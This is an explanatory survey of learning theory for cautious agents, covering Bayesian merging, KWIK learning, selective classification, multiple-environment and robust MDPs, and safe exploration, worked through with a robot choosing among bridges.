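David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a similar but much more general result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on their theorem, describes two observers who start with different beliefs and watch the same data forever. Suppose an observer gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true model. Then, with probability 1, the total variation distance between the observer's forecast of the whole future and the true forecast shrinks to zero.

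This applies even to questions that no finite number of observations can settle. One example in Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is whether all ravens are black. If they are, the observer's probability for that claim approaches 1, although there are always more ravens to check.

A Bayesian who averages over a list of candidates that includes the truth meets the condition, because the average gives every event at least the true model's prior times its true probability. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that the condition is essentially necessary too. The condition fails, for example, for an observer who thinks a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1 and gives no single value a positive probability. The observer's forecast for the next toss still becomes accurate. But the coin's long-run frequency of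 heads will exactly equal its true bias, which the observer gives a probability of zero, so the distance over the whole future stays at 1.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on a Bayesian reading of "with probability 1", the theorem describes only what a forecaster believes will happen. It applies to the real world only if the world behaves like one of the models in question.

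The theorem concerns the observer's averaged forecast, which can be accurate even when the forecasts being averaged are wrong. An agent that plans with a plausible set uses every member's forecast, so Cohen and Hutter prove a stronger result, which they call Merging of Top Opinions. For any β below 1, the distance between the truth and the farthest candidate in the plausible set shrinks to zero with probability 1.

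Cohen and Hutter's proof starts from an earlier result of Hutter's, that each candidate either merges with the truth or has a posterior that goes to zero. If the list is infinite, new false candidates could still keep entering the plausible set as old ones left. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by showing that the limits of all the posteriors add up to 1. A finite group of candidates therefore ends up with almost all the probability, and each of them merges with the truth. Eventually the plausible set contains only candidates from that group.

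### How many mistakes to expect

Merging happens in the limit, so it doesn't bound the agent's errors along the way. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, bounds the error of the averaged forecast. Let w be the prior of the true model. The average gives any record at least w times its true probability, so the evidence favoring the true model over the average can never exceed ln(1/w) nats, however long the record. The expected squared error of each forecast is at most the expected increase in that evidence at that step, so the total expected squared error over the agent's whole life is also at most ln(1/w).

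For a prior of 0.1 the bound is 2.3, and for a prior of one in a million it is only 13.8. With the prior of 0.1, the agent's forecast for the next observation will on average be off by more than 0.1 on at most 230 steps in its entire life. If every candidate makes definite predictions, each wrong forecast eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so an agent with a thousand equally likely candidates makes at most nine wrong forecasts. But the bound doesn't restrict when these mistakes happen, and one of them could be fatal.

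The known bound for plausible sets is far weaker. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that if an agent uses the lowest probability any plausible candidate gives to each outcome, its total squared error is at most (24/w + 12)/α³. For w = 0.1 and α = 0.005, this is about 2 billion, compared with 2.3 for the average. They don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved, so caution may add much less error than this bound allows.

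Approximation can also weaken the bound. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a learned predictor whose KL divergence from the ideal average is at most η over the whole record. In an environment with prior w, its total squared error can exceed the ideal predictor's by an amount of order η/w. With η = 0.01 bits and a prior of one in a million, the excess is around 10,000. The worst case is a predictor that goes wrong only after an opening sequence of observations that is very rare overall but certain in that environment. The extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments according to their priors, so a learned predictor can have an excellent average score and still fail badly in an unusual environment.

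### What the agent never tries

All these theorems are about predicting a sequence. In their work on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues apply them to agents by imagining an outside observer who knows the agent's policy and forecasts its entire history. The observer's forecasts become accurate, but only for what follows the actions the agent actually takes. Leike (2016) states in *Exploration Potential* that an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows without its model approaching the truth, and without learning the value of any other policy, including the best one.

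Suppose the delivery robot at the two old bridges takes the ferry every day for ten years. Like the agent that always took action c in the trap example, it gets no evidence about which of its two candidate models is right. The models make the same predictions about the ferry trips, but they still disagree as much as possible about the bridges.

If an agent has a rich list of candidate models, then for every action it has never taken, the list includes a model that matches the true environment until the agent takes that action and differs afterwards. Cohen and Hutter construct a similar model for any event that has not yet happened. It behaves exactly like the true environment until the event occurs, then never gives reward again. If this model's prior is a hundredth of the true model's, its posterior is still exactly a hundredth of the true model's after a million steps without the event.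 Cohen and Hutter use these models to make an agent avoid dangers that nobody has described to it.

But the same persistence can keep an agent from a better option. Suppose the north bridge is sound and crossing it is worth 1, but the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to a candidate in which anything except the ferry destroys the robot. Crossing the bridge then has an expected value of 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the ferry. The robot therefore always takes the ferry and never learns that the bridge is sound. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls such a belief dogmatic, because it keeps the agent from taking the action that could correct it.

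In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments. They show that a suitably chosen prior can make it follow any computable policy whose rewards stay above some positive level. The agent may then never explore, yet its estimate of its own policy's value still converges to the true value. Accurate predictions about its own path are therefore no evidence for or against an agent's fears, since the record would be the same whether or not those fears were justified.

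Plausible models also come to agree about actions the agent keeps trying. Cohen and Hutter prove that they come to agree with the truth about another policy, over any fixed number of steps, if the agent keeps giving each of that policy's actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability the policy would give it. A mentor can take these actions instead, since that provides the same evidence. But repeated trials don't help with an action that might be irreversible.

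An agent can at least calculate how much disagreement remains off its path. Leike proposes a measure called *exploration potential*. For each candidate, it takes the policy that is best in that candidate and finds the gap between the policy's value there and the agent's current estimate of its value. It then averages these gaps, weighted by the candidates' posterior probabilities. If the robot thinks the two bridge candidates are equally likely, it values crossing the north bridge at 1/2, but crossing is worth 1 in the candidate where that bridge is sound, so the gap is 1/2. The gap for the south bridge is also 1/2, so the exploration potential is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 however often the robot takes the ferry.

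Leike shows that the loss from following the policy with the highest estimated value is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the agent's error in estimating that policy's value, which shrinks with experience. The second is the exploration potential divided by the posterior probability of the true model. For the robot, the second term is 1, the full range of possible values, so even after ten years of perfect predictions, the bound does not limit how much the robot could be losing by staying on the ferry.

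## How can an agent tell its candidate models apart without an irreversible mistake?

The delivery robot that takes the ferry for ten years never learns which old bridge is sound. To learn this, it must notice where its candidate models disagree, then find evidence that tells them apart without risking a fall into the river. Theorists have mostly studied the first task as a prediction problem in which someone supplies the right answer on request. The second task is harder because the agent may have to produce the evidence itself.

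### Answering only when the candidates agree

*Knows What It Knows* (KWIK; Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for a learner that may decline to answer. For each input, a KWIK learner must output either a prediction within ε of the correct value or "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees the correct value, sometimes with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a fixed bound, since otherwise a learner could meet the standard by never predicting.

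The inputs may come in any order, including the worst one for the learner. Much of learning theory instead assumes that every input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, an assumption that rarely holds for an agent.

If the list of hypotheses is finite and the answers contain no noise, an *enumeration algorithm* meets the standard. It keeps every hypothesis that fits all the answers so far. If the remaining hypotheses all make the same prediction, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know", receives the answer and discards every hypothesis that predicted incorrectly.

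Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of eight bridges is rotten, so it has eight hypotheses, one for each bridge. It can phone an engineer who knows the condition of every bridge. At bridge 1, one hypothesis predicts that the bridge is rotten and seven predict that it is sound, so the robot phones. The engineer answers that it is sound, which eliminates one hypothesis. If bridges 2 to 7 are also sound, the robot knows after seven calls that bridge 8 is rotten. If the engineer had instead reported that bridge 3 was rotten, that answer would have eliminated all the other hypotheses, and the robot could have used the other bridges without calling again.

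The learner outputs "I don't know" only when at least two surviving hypotheses disagree, so each answer it receives eliminates at least one of them. The true hypothesis always survives, so with |H| hypotheses the learner outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, which is seven times for the eight bridges.

This bound can be small even when the number of possible inputs is huge. Li and colleagues describe a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the troublemaker, is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, and a learner that memorised the result for each group might need to be given every result. But there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs to be given at most 379 results.

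### The price of never being wrong

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs far less help. Majority voting always outputs the prediction that most of the remaining hypotheses make. It makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, as does the averaged forecast of equally likely candidates. With a million hypotheses, that is at most 19 mistakes, while the enumeration algorithm may need 999,999 answers.

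Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* how wide the gap can be between a learner that may make a mistake and one that may not, using a class with the same structure as the eight bridges. Majority voting predicts that every bridge is sound until it is wrong once, so it makes at most one mistake, even with a million bridges, but that mistake would drop the robot into the river. A learner that may never be wrong has to ask about each new bridge until it finds the rotten one or only one bridge is left.

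Sayedi and colleagues also show that a learner needs far fewer questions if it may make one mistake. Before that mistake, it asks only when at least √|H| hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise predicts what the majority predicts. Each answer eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so it can ask at most √|H| times. If it makes the mistake, fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain, and the enumeration algorithm needs fewer than √|H| further questions. The total is at most 2√|H|, and a refinement lowers it to about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake cuts the number of questions from 999,999 to about 1,400.

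This tradeoff is good if mistakes do little harm. But the learner errs exactly when it overrules a small minority of hypotheses that turns out to be right. At the eight bridges, only one hypothesis ever predicts that the next bridge will collapse, so the learner would never ask and would cross each bridge until one collapsed.

A cautious agent needs more data when observations are noisy, because a single observation no longer refutes a hypothesis. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within ε, Li and colleagues' learner collects (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses before it predicts anything, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, that is 185 tosses for an accuracy of 0.1 and about 18,400 for an accuracy of 0.01. When there are several hypotheses, their algorithm compares them in pairs. If two predictions differ too much, it outputs "I don't know" and adds each hypothesis's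 squared error to a running total. It drops the hypothesis with the larger total only after enough of these trials.

### What to do with "I don't know"

Li and colleagues developed the framework for agents that explore, and they illustrate it with a choice between three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It takes the middle route, which costs 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit everything it has observed and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other routes. An agent that trusts these weights will therefore take the middle route forever, even though the top route actually costs 12.

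A KWIK learner instead checks which costs follow from its data. The features of every stretch on the bottom route are combinations of features it has already seen, so it can work out that this route costs 14 without trying it. The top route includes a stretch whose cost the data do not constrain. The agent provisionally assumes that this stretch costs nothing, tries the route and finds that it is the best. With d features, such an agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

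When a KWIK ("knows what it knows") algorithm outputs "I don't know" for an action, the agent treats this as a reason to try it. Kearns and Singh's algorithm, with its "known" states, and many other efficient exploration algorithms work similarly. In an environment with traps, this approach would lead the agent into them. KWIK can identify the actions whose results the agent cannot predict, but the agent still needs a separate rule for whether to try them, avoid them or ask a mentor.

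The standard also assumes realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses on the list is correct. If all of them are wrong, those not yet ruled out may still agree on a false prediction, and the learner will output it with full confidence. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK to this case.

### How fast the disputed region shrinks

A KWIK bound limits the number of questions a learner asks over its lifetime, but it doesn't show what share of inputs the learner can handle after a given amount of experience. That share can be measured in *selective classification*, where a learner first receives m labelled examples and must then either classify or reject each new input. The learner's *coverage* is the share of inputs it classifies, and its *risk* is the share of those that it gets wrong.

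El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a learner that classifies an input only if every hypothesis consistent with the examples agrees on it. If the labels are free of noise and the learner's set of hypotheses H includes the true one, its risk is zero. They prove that no other learner with a guaranteed risk of zero can classify a larger share of inputs. If H is finite, the share of inputs rejected after m examples is at most of order (|H| + ln(1/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ, so doubling the number of examples halves the bound.

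This guarantee does not extend to infinite lists in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the hypotheses are straight-line boundaries between two classes, and a learner can guarantee zero risk only by rejecting every input.

The *disagreement coefficient* helps to explain when this happens. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, defines it by taking all hypotheses that differ from a given one, usually the true one, on at most a share r of the inputs. Some inputs are in dispute, because at least two of these hypotheses classify them differently. The coefficient θ is the largest value, over all r, of

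(share of inputs in dispute) / r.

Suppose the robot has to learn the heaviest load a bridge can carry. The robot's loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 tonne, and the true limit is 0.6 tonnes. Hypotheses that are wrong about at most 1% of loads put the limit between 0.59 and 0.61 tonnes, so they disagree on only 2% of loads. The coefficient is therefore 2, and the region of disagreement shrinks in proportion to the error rate.

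Now suppose the bridge is dangerous only if the robot walks at a pace that makes the bridge swing. The paces are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the dangerous band is 0.01 wide. A hypothesis that places a tiny dangerous band somewhere else is wrong about little more than 1% of paces, but for every pace, at least one such hypothesis is wrong. Hanneke's formula for a band of width w is θ = max(1/w, 4), which gives 100 here and 4 for a band of width 0.5. When danger is rare, the learner therefore stays unsure about almost every pace until its hypotheses are very accurate.

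For sufficiently simple classes, the error of the surviving hypotheses falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the size of the disputed region is at most θ times that error. If θ is small, a learner that asks for labels only in the disputed region soon has few left to request. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012) made this connection exact for noise-free problems by turning a selective classifier into a learner that asks for a label whenever the classifier would reject.

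With noise, even the best hypothesis makes some errors, so the learner has to keep every hypothesis whose error rate on the examples is close to the lowest. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that the disagreement coefficient also governs how fast the rejected region shrinks in this case. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2019) proves that a fast-shrinking rejected region, a small disagreement coefficient and a large saving in questions are equivalent. But the guarantee with noise is weaker than zero risk, because wherever the learner answers, it agrees with the best hypothesis on the list, which may itself be wrong. The bound on the rejected region also includes a term proportional to that hypothesis's error rate, and this term does not shrink as the data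 grow.

All these results measure the region of disagreement by how often inputs fall into it under a fixed distribution, but an agent changes that distribution when it changes its policy. Even if the hypotheses disagree on only 1% of past situations, a new plan could keep the agent in that 1% all the time, much as the planner in Suwandi's example always picked the one series of choices that its model got badly wrong.

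### Ambiguous lessons

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016) describes a broader version of the detection problem, which it calls *inductive ambiguity identification*. A system should notice when its training data leave the right answer badly underdetermined, and ask a person only then. The paper illustrates this with a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers later noticed that the photos showed all the Soviet tanks on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness.

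A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would find that they disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and a person's answer would rule one of them out. Ordinary training produces a single network, so there is no second hypothesis to disagree with it. A Bayesian learner keeps both hypotheses, but only if its model includes a variable for whether brightness is relevant.

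Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and found existing methods too weak. *Conformal prediction*, for example, outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which is not enough if one error can be disastrous. It also assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. That assumption fails if the Soviets respond to the classifier by disguising their tanks. KWIK can handle changing inputs, but its efficient algorithms covered only simple hypothesis classes and required one of the hypotheses to be correct. An extension by Szita and Szepesvári (2011) allowed some error in the hypotheses, but the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear hypotheses.

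Later work has removed some of these restrictions, though not all at once. The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can use very general models of whole histories and does not assume independent inputs, but the true model must still be on its list. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv drop the need for a correct hypothesis but still assume a fixed distribution. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several neural network classifiers to fit the same labelled examples while disagreeing on unlabelled ones, then use a few extra labels to choose between them. In the tank story, this could produce both a brightness detector and a tank detector if the unlabelled photographs included American tanks in sunshine. However, there is no guarantee that any of the classifiers has learned the intended distinction.

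### One policy for several environments

An agent in the field may have no one available to label a photograph, and then it has to find out for itself. A *multiple-environment MDP* describes this situation when the candidates form a finite list. The environments share the same states and actions but have different transition probabilities. The agent always sees its current state but does not know which environment it is in, and it needs one policy that succeeds in all of them. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018; first published in 2014) gives the example of a treatment plan that must work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart beforehand. The plan can depend on how the patient responds.

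The environment stays the same throughout, so what the agent learns remains useful, whereas many robust MDPs let it change from step to step.

An action *distinguishes* two environments if its possible results have different probabilities in them. Sometimes a single result rules out an environment. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a deck with one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes before she has to name the missing card. Each card she sees rules out the environment where that card is missing, and she needs about 230 looks on average to see all 51 cards and be certain of the answer. If the deck instead contains one duplicate, no single card rules out any environment. She can only keep looking and then name the card that has come up most often, and her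 chance of being right approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The robot's two old bridges can illustrate the second case. The north bridge is sound in candidate A and the south bridge in candidate B. Suppose that when the robot throws a stone at the north bridge, it creaks with a probability of 0.3 if it is sound and 0.6 if it is rotten. The stones do no damage. Raskin and Sankur's method is to repeat such a test K times and see which side of the midpoint, here 45%, the observed frequency falls on. If the two probabilities differ by Δ,

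K = 2 ln(1/ε)/Δ²

tests are enough to keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below ε in either environment. For ε = 0.01 the robot needs 103 throws, and for one in a million it needs 308.

Their analysis counts only whether the agent eventually succeeds, so it doesn't penalize delay. If the robot discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99 and each throw takes one step, 103 throws reduce the value of a successful crossing from 1 to about 0.36, and the ferry, worth 0.6, is better. With 20 throws, the robot could cross the north bridge after eight creaks or fewer and the south bridge otherwise. This policy is worth at least 0.72 under either candidate, which beats the ferry, but in candidate A the robot ends up in the river about one time in nine. A quick test may therefore give enough expected reward and still be far too risky if people would give up almost any amount of reward to avoid losing the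 robot.

The tests must also leave the agent free to continue. If each stone had a one in a thousand chance of breaking a sound bridge, 103 throws would have about a 10% chance of breaking it, far more than the 1% risk of error they were meant to achieve. Raskin and Sankur formalise the safe case as a *double end-component*, a set of states and actions within which, in both environments, the agent can remain forever and reach every state from every other. If the set contains a distinguishing action, the agent can identify the environment as reliably as it likes before it leaves. A computer can find all such sets quickly.

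In Kosoy's trap with a harmless third action, c, the agent can stay in a double end-component by repeating c, but c has the same effect in both environments. Actions a and b distinguish the environments, but each leads to the trap in one environment. The agent therefore has no safe test, and it can work this out from its two models before acting.

### How hard it is to find such a policy

Planning gets harder as the number of environments grows, because the best test may depend on the results of earlier ones. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an example in which an agent must work out which of three environments it is in and can ask two questions. The first question separates one environment from the other two, and the agent needs the second only if those two remain. With many environments, a policy may need a different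 plan for every subset that could remain, and the number of subsets doubles with each added environment.

The table compares three goals, each of which the policy must meet in every environment. The last column is for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent may never see its full current state.

| Goal | Two environments | Any number of environments | Partially observable MDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
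| Reach the target with probability 1 | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach it with a probability as close to 1 as desired | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Reach it with at least a given probability, up to a small error | NP-hard | Solvable in doubly exponential memory | Undecidable |

Raskin and Sankur proved the results for two environments. Van der Vegt and colleagues proved that the first goal is PSPACE-complete for any number of environments, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the other two results for any number of environments. They also showed that the second goal takes only polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed, so the problem is much easier for an agent with three candidates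 and a very large map than for one with hundreds of candidates.

These problems are easier than those for partially observable MDPs, partly because once the agent rules out an environment, it stays ruled out. In a partially observable MDP, the agent can work out its state and then lose track of it again.

### Enlarging a safe area step by step

There are often too many candidates to list. A robot on a frozen lake may not know how thick the ice is at any point, so every possible map of the ice's thickness is a candidate. The robot can still explore safely if the thickness at one point helps predict the thickness nearby.

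*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm for this kind of problem. The agent knows where each action leads, but not how safe each state is. It starts from a few states it knows are safe and takes a noisy measurement of safety at each state it visits. A *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, turns these measurements into an estimate and a confidence interval for every state. The agent also needs a limit L on how much safety can change per unit of distance between states.

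Suppose the ice must be at least 10 cm thick to carry the robot, and its thickness changes by at most 2 cm per metre. The robot measures the ice where it stands as 15 cm thick, plus or minus 1 cm. The ice there is therefore at least 14 cm thick, and it must be at least 10 cm thick for the next two metres. The robot walks two metres, measures 13 cm, plus or minus 1 cm, and can safely walk one more metre. If the lower limit of a measurement is 10 cm, the robot can go no further in that direction, though more measurements might narrow the interval and extend the safe area.

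SafeMDP adds a state to its safe set only if the agent can also reach it and return through safe states. Thick ice at the bottom of a slippery bank may be safe to stand on, but a robot that slid down to it would be stuck. The rule therefore applies the pessimistic bound to every state on the round trip.

The algorithm uses the optimistic end of its confidence intervals to find safe states where a favourable measurement could prove that new states are safe, then visits the most uncertain of them. This avoids needlessly precise measurements in the middle of the safe area. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has explored everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on elevation maps of Mars, with a simulated rover that had to avoid steep slopes.

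The guarantee depends on assumptions about smoothness that the robot cannot fully check with its measurements. If the thickness of the ice could change by 4 cm per metre, the robot's first two-metre walk might have taken it from 14 cm of ice to 6 cm. If its designers assumed 8 cm per metre, it could walk only half a metre after the first measurement and would stop much sooner. Some dangers do not vary smoothly at all. A crack has almost no width, and knowing the strength of one bridge may not help predict the strength of the next.

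*ActSafe* (2024), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, extends the approach to agents that do not know where their actions lead. The agent learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain that model is. It considers only policies whose expected total harm, for example from collisions, stays below a limit under every version of the model it still finds plausible. From these, it chooses a policy that is likely to visit states where the model is uncertain. As the agent learns more, more policies meet the limit. The theory requires a safe starting point and uncertainty estimates that include the true environment, and a limit on expected harm still permits an occasional accident. The researchers also built a neural-network version that can learn from camera images, but nobody can prove that its uncertainty estimates are reliable.

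Neither method can get past a dangerous region that separates the agent from the evidence it needs. Suppose a channel of thin ice runs across the middle of the lake, with thick ice on the far side. The robot's pessimistic bound falls by 2 cm with every metre, so a measurement of at least 14 cm can't show that ice five metres away is safe. The robot will map its own side of the lake completely and then stop. SafeMDP's guarantee still holds, since it covers only what the agent can reach safely. Any explorer that refuses every step that some plausible map marks as unsafe would have to stop there too. To learn about the far side, the robot would need evidence it can gather from its own side, such as a radar reading or a report from somebody who has already been across.

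## What does an agent gain and lose by planning for the worst candidate?

When an agent has no safe way to find out which candidate model is right, it has to act while the models still disagree. It can choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models. Decision theorists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's choices fit this rule, for some set of probability distributions, exactly when its preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of these axioms, such as transitivity, also belong to ordinary expected utility theory. One that doesn't is uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, if the two old bridges are the only options and there is no ferry, a maxmin robot would rather toss a coin to choose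 between them, which is worth 0.5 in both candidates, than pick either bridge outright, which is worth 0 in the worst case.

That preference conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The robot is indifferent between north and south, but if it mixes each of them half and half with south, the mixture of north and south is worth 0.5, while south mixed with itself is still worth 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option is equally good in every candidate, as the ferry is. Their theorem does not specify which candidates belong in the set.

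### Working backwards from the worst case

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, applied the rule to MDPs, and Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a similar method independently. In a *robust MDP*, each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [(1 − γ) r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

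where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the planner finds the distribution that makes the action look worst, then it picks the action that looks best on that basis.

Suppose the robot stands on the near bank of a river, at a bridge that may be icy. The far bank has value 1, the river has value 0, and the planner currently estimates the near bank's value at 0.5. Crossing earns no reward in itself, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot can run or creep, and either way it may end up back on the near bank.

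| Action | Candidate | Far bank | Near bank | River | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Dry | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.9 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.855 |
| Run | Icy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.9 × (0.70 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.675 |
| Creep | Dry | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.9 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.765 |
| Creep | Icy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.9 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.720 |

The worst-case value is 0.675 for running and 0.72 for creeping, so the planner chooses to creep and raises its estimate for the near bank from 0.5 to 0.72. A planner that gave the two candidates equal weight would run, because running averages 0.765 and creeping 0.743. As the robust planner repeats the update, its estimate rises to 0.799, then 0.828, and eventually settles at 0.844. Iyengar proves that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP.

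### What the agent gains

If the true environment is in the set, the robot's actual expected value is at least the worst-case value it calculated. This protects the robot from choosing an action only because a model overestimates that action's value.

Suppose the robot has a record of past crossings and can't collect more data. An old bridge held in 2 of 2 crossings, and a new bridge held in 900 of 1,000. A planner that ranks the bridges by observed success rate picks the old one, at 100%. But the 95% lower confidence limit is about 22% for the old bridge and 88% for the new one, so a pessimistic planner picks the new one.

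Planning for the worst candidate limits the agent's loss, which is easy to prove. Let L(π) be a policy's worst-case value and V(π) its true value, which is at least L(π). The pessimistic planner picks the policy with the highest L. That policy's true value is at least L(π\*), where π\* is the best policy, so the agent loses at most V(π\*) − L(π\*). The loss is small if the data describe the best policy well, even if they describe everything else poorly. Jamieson contrasts this with planning from the best estimate, where the loss also depends on the uncertainty about the chosen policy.

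Iyengar builds the sets from data. For each state and action, the set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a limit, which is inversely proportional to the number of observations. If the robot has fallen 5 times in 100 crossings, a 95% set contains fall probabilities of up to about 9.8%, and the planner uses that figure. The confidence level applies to each set separately. If a plan depends on 100 sets estimated from independent data, the chance that all of them contain the true distribution is 0.6%. To have a 95% chance overall, each set would need a confidence level of about 99.95%.

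Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. With 95% sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, and more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case the sets allowed. The robust policy maximises worst-case earnings, so it can't do worse than the ordinary one in that case, and the 15% loss is therefore the more informative result. Iyengar attributes this modest loss to the two policies differing in only a few critical states. The experiments were preliminary and covered only three simulated problems.

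### Worst cases that no candidate contains

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is valid only if the sets of candidate distributions are *rectangular*, meaning that the distribution for one state and action doesn't limit what it can be for any other. Iyengar describes the problem as a game against an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the distributions. Under rectangularity, no pick restricts the adversary's later picks.

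This assumption makes planning tractable. If there are 100 states and two possible distributions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to combine them, but the planner solves only 100 small problems in each round. For the sets Iyengar recommends, robust planning takes longer than ordinary planning by a factor of at most roughly the logarithm of the number of states. In tests with 500 states, it took about twice as long. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that the standard planning algorithms for MDPs, value iteration and policy iteration, both carry over to robust planning.

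But rectangularity can greatly exaggerate the danger. Suppose a route crosses ten bridges, and the robot knows that exactly one of them is damaged and has a 30% chance of collapsing. There are ten candidates, one for each bridge, and in every one the robot has a 70% chance of arriving. A rectangular planner treats every bridge as if it were the damaged one, so it calculates a 2.8% chance of arriving (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028) and sends the robot home. It has combined the worst parts of all ten candidates into an environment with ten damaged bridges, which isn't itself one of the candidates.

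Rectangularity also makes learning look useless, because it lets the environment switch candidates between steps. At the two old bridges, a maxmin agent that compares whole policies would test the north bridge with 20 stones, a policy worth at least 0.72 in both candidates. A rectangular planner takes the ferry instead, which is worth 0.6.

Iyengar recognised this problem and distinguished a static adversary, who must pick the same distribution each time the agent repeats an action in the same state, from a dynamic one, who can change it. Both can do equal harm to an agent that follows a fixed rule based only on the current state, but the difference matters for agents that learn. A dynamic adversary can be realistic on a road network, where traffic may have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction. A static adversary fits better in a data network, where a message can return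 to the same node long before conditions change.

Researchers have tried to find sets that make the worst case less exaggerated. One option is *s-rectangularity*, where the adversary still chooses separately for each state but chooses for all the actions in that state together. At the two old bridges, the adversary must then make either the north or the south bridge rotten, so the coin toss keeps its worst-case value of 0.5. If it could choose separately for each action, both bridges would be rotten and the coin toss would be worth 0. But s-rectangularity doesn't help with the ten bridges in a row, because the robot meets each one in a different state.

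### Why not drop the assumption?

The obvious remedy is to let the adversary choose only whole candidates, but this makes planning hard even when there are just two. Suppose the robot has five parcels, worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and sends each over the north or the south bridge without learning whether the others arrived. In candidate A only the parcels sent north arrive, and in candidate B only those sent south do. The best plan without randomisation is to split the parcels into two groups of equal value, 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, and send one group over each bridge, so that parcels worth 15 arrive in either candidate. The robot can't find this plan by considering each parcel separately, because each one is worth 0 in the worst case whichever bridge it takes.

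Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every list. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for general sets of candidates. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that it remains NP-hard with only two candidates if the policy must pick a definite action based on the current state and time. Randomising would solve the parcel problem, since the robot could toss a coin for each parcel. But Li also constructs cases with two candidates where randomised policies have local optima. A planner that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck at one of these, even though a much better policy exists.

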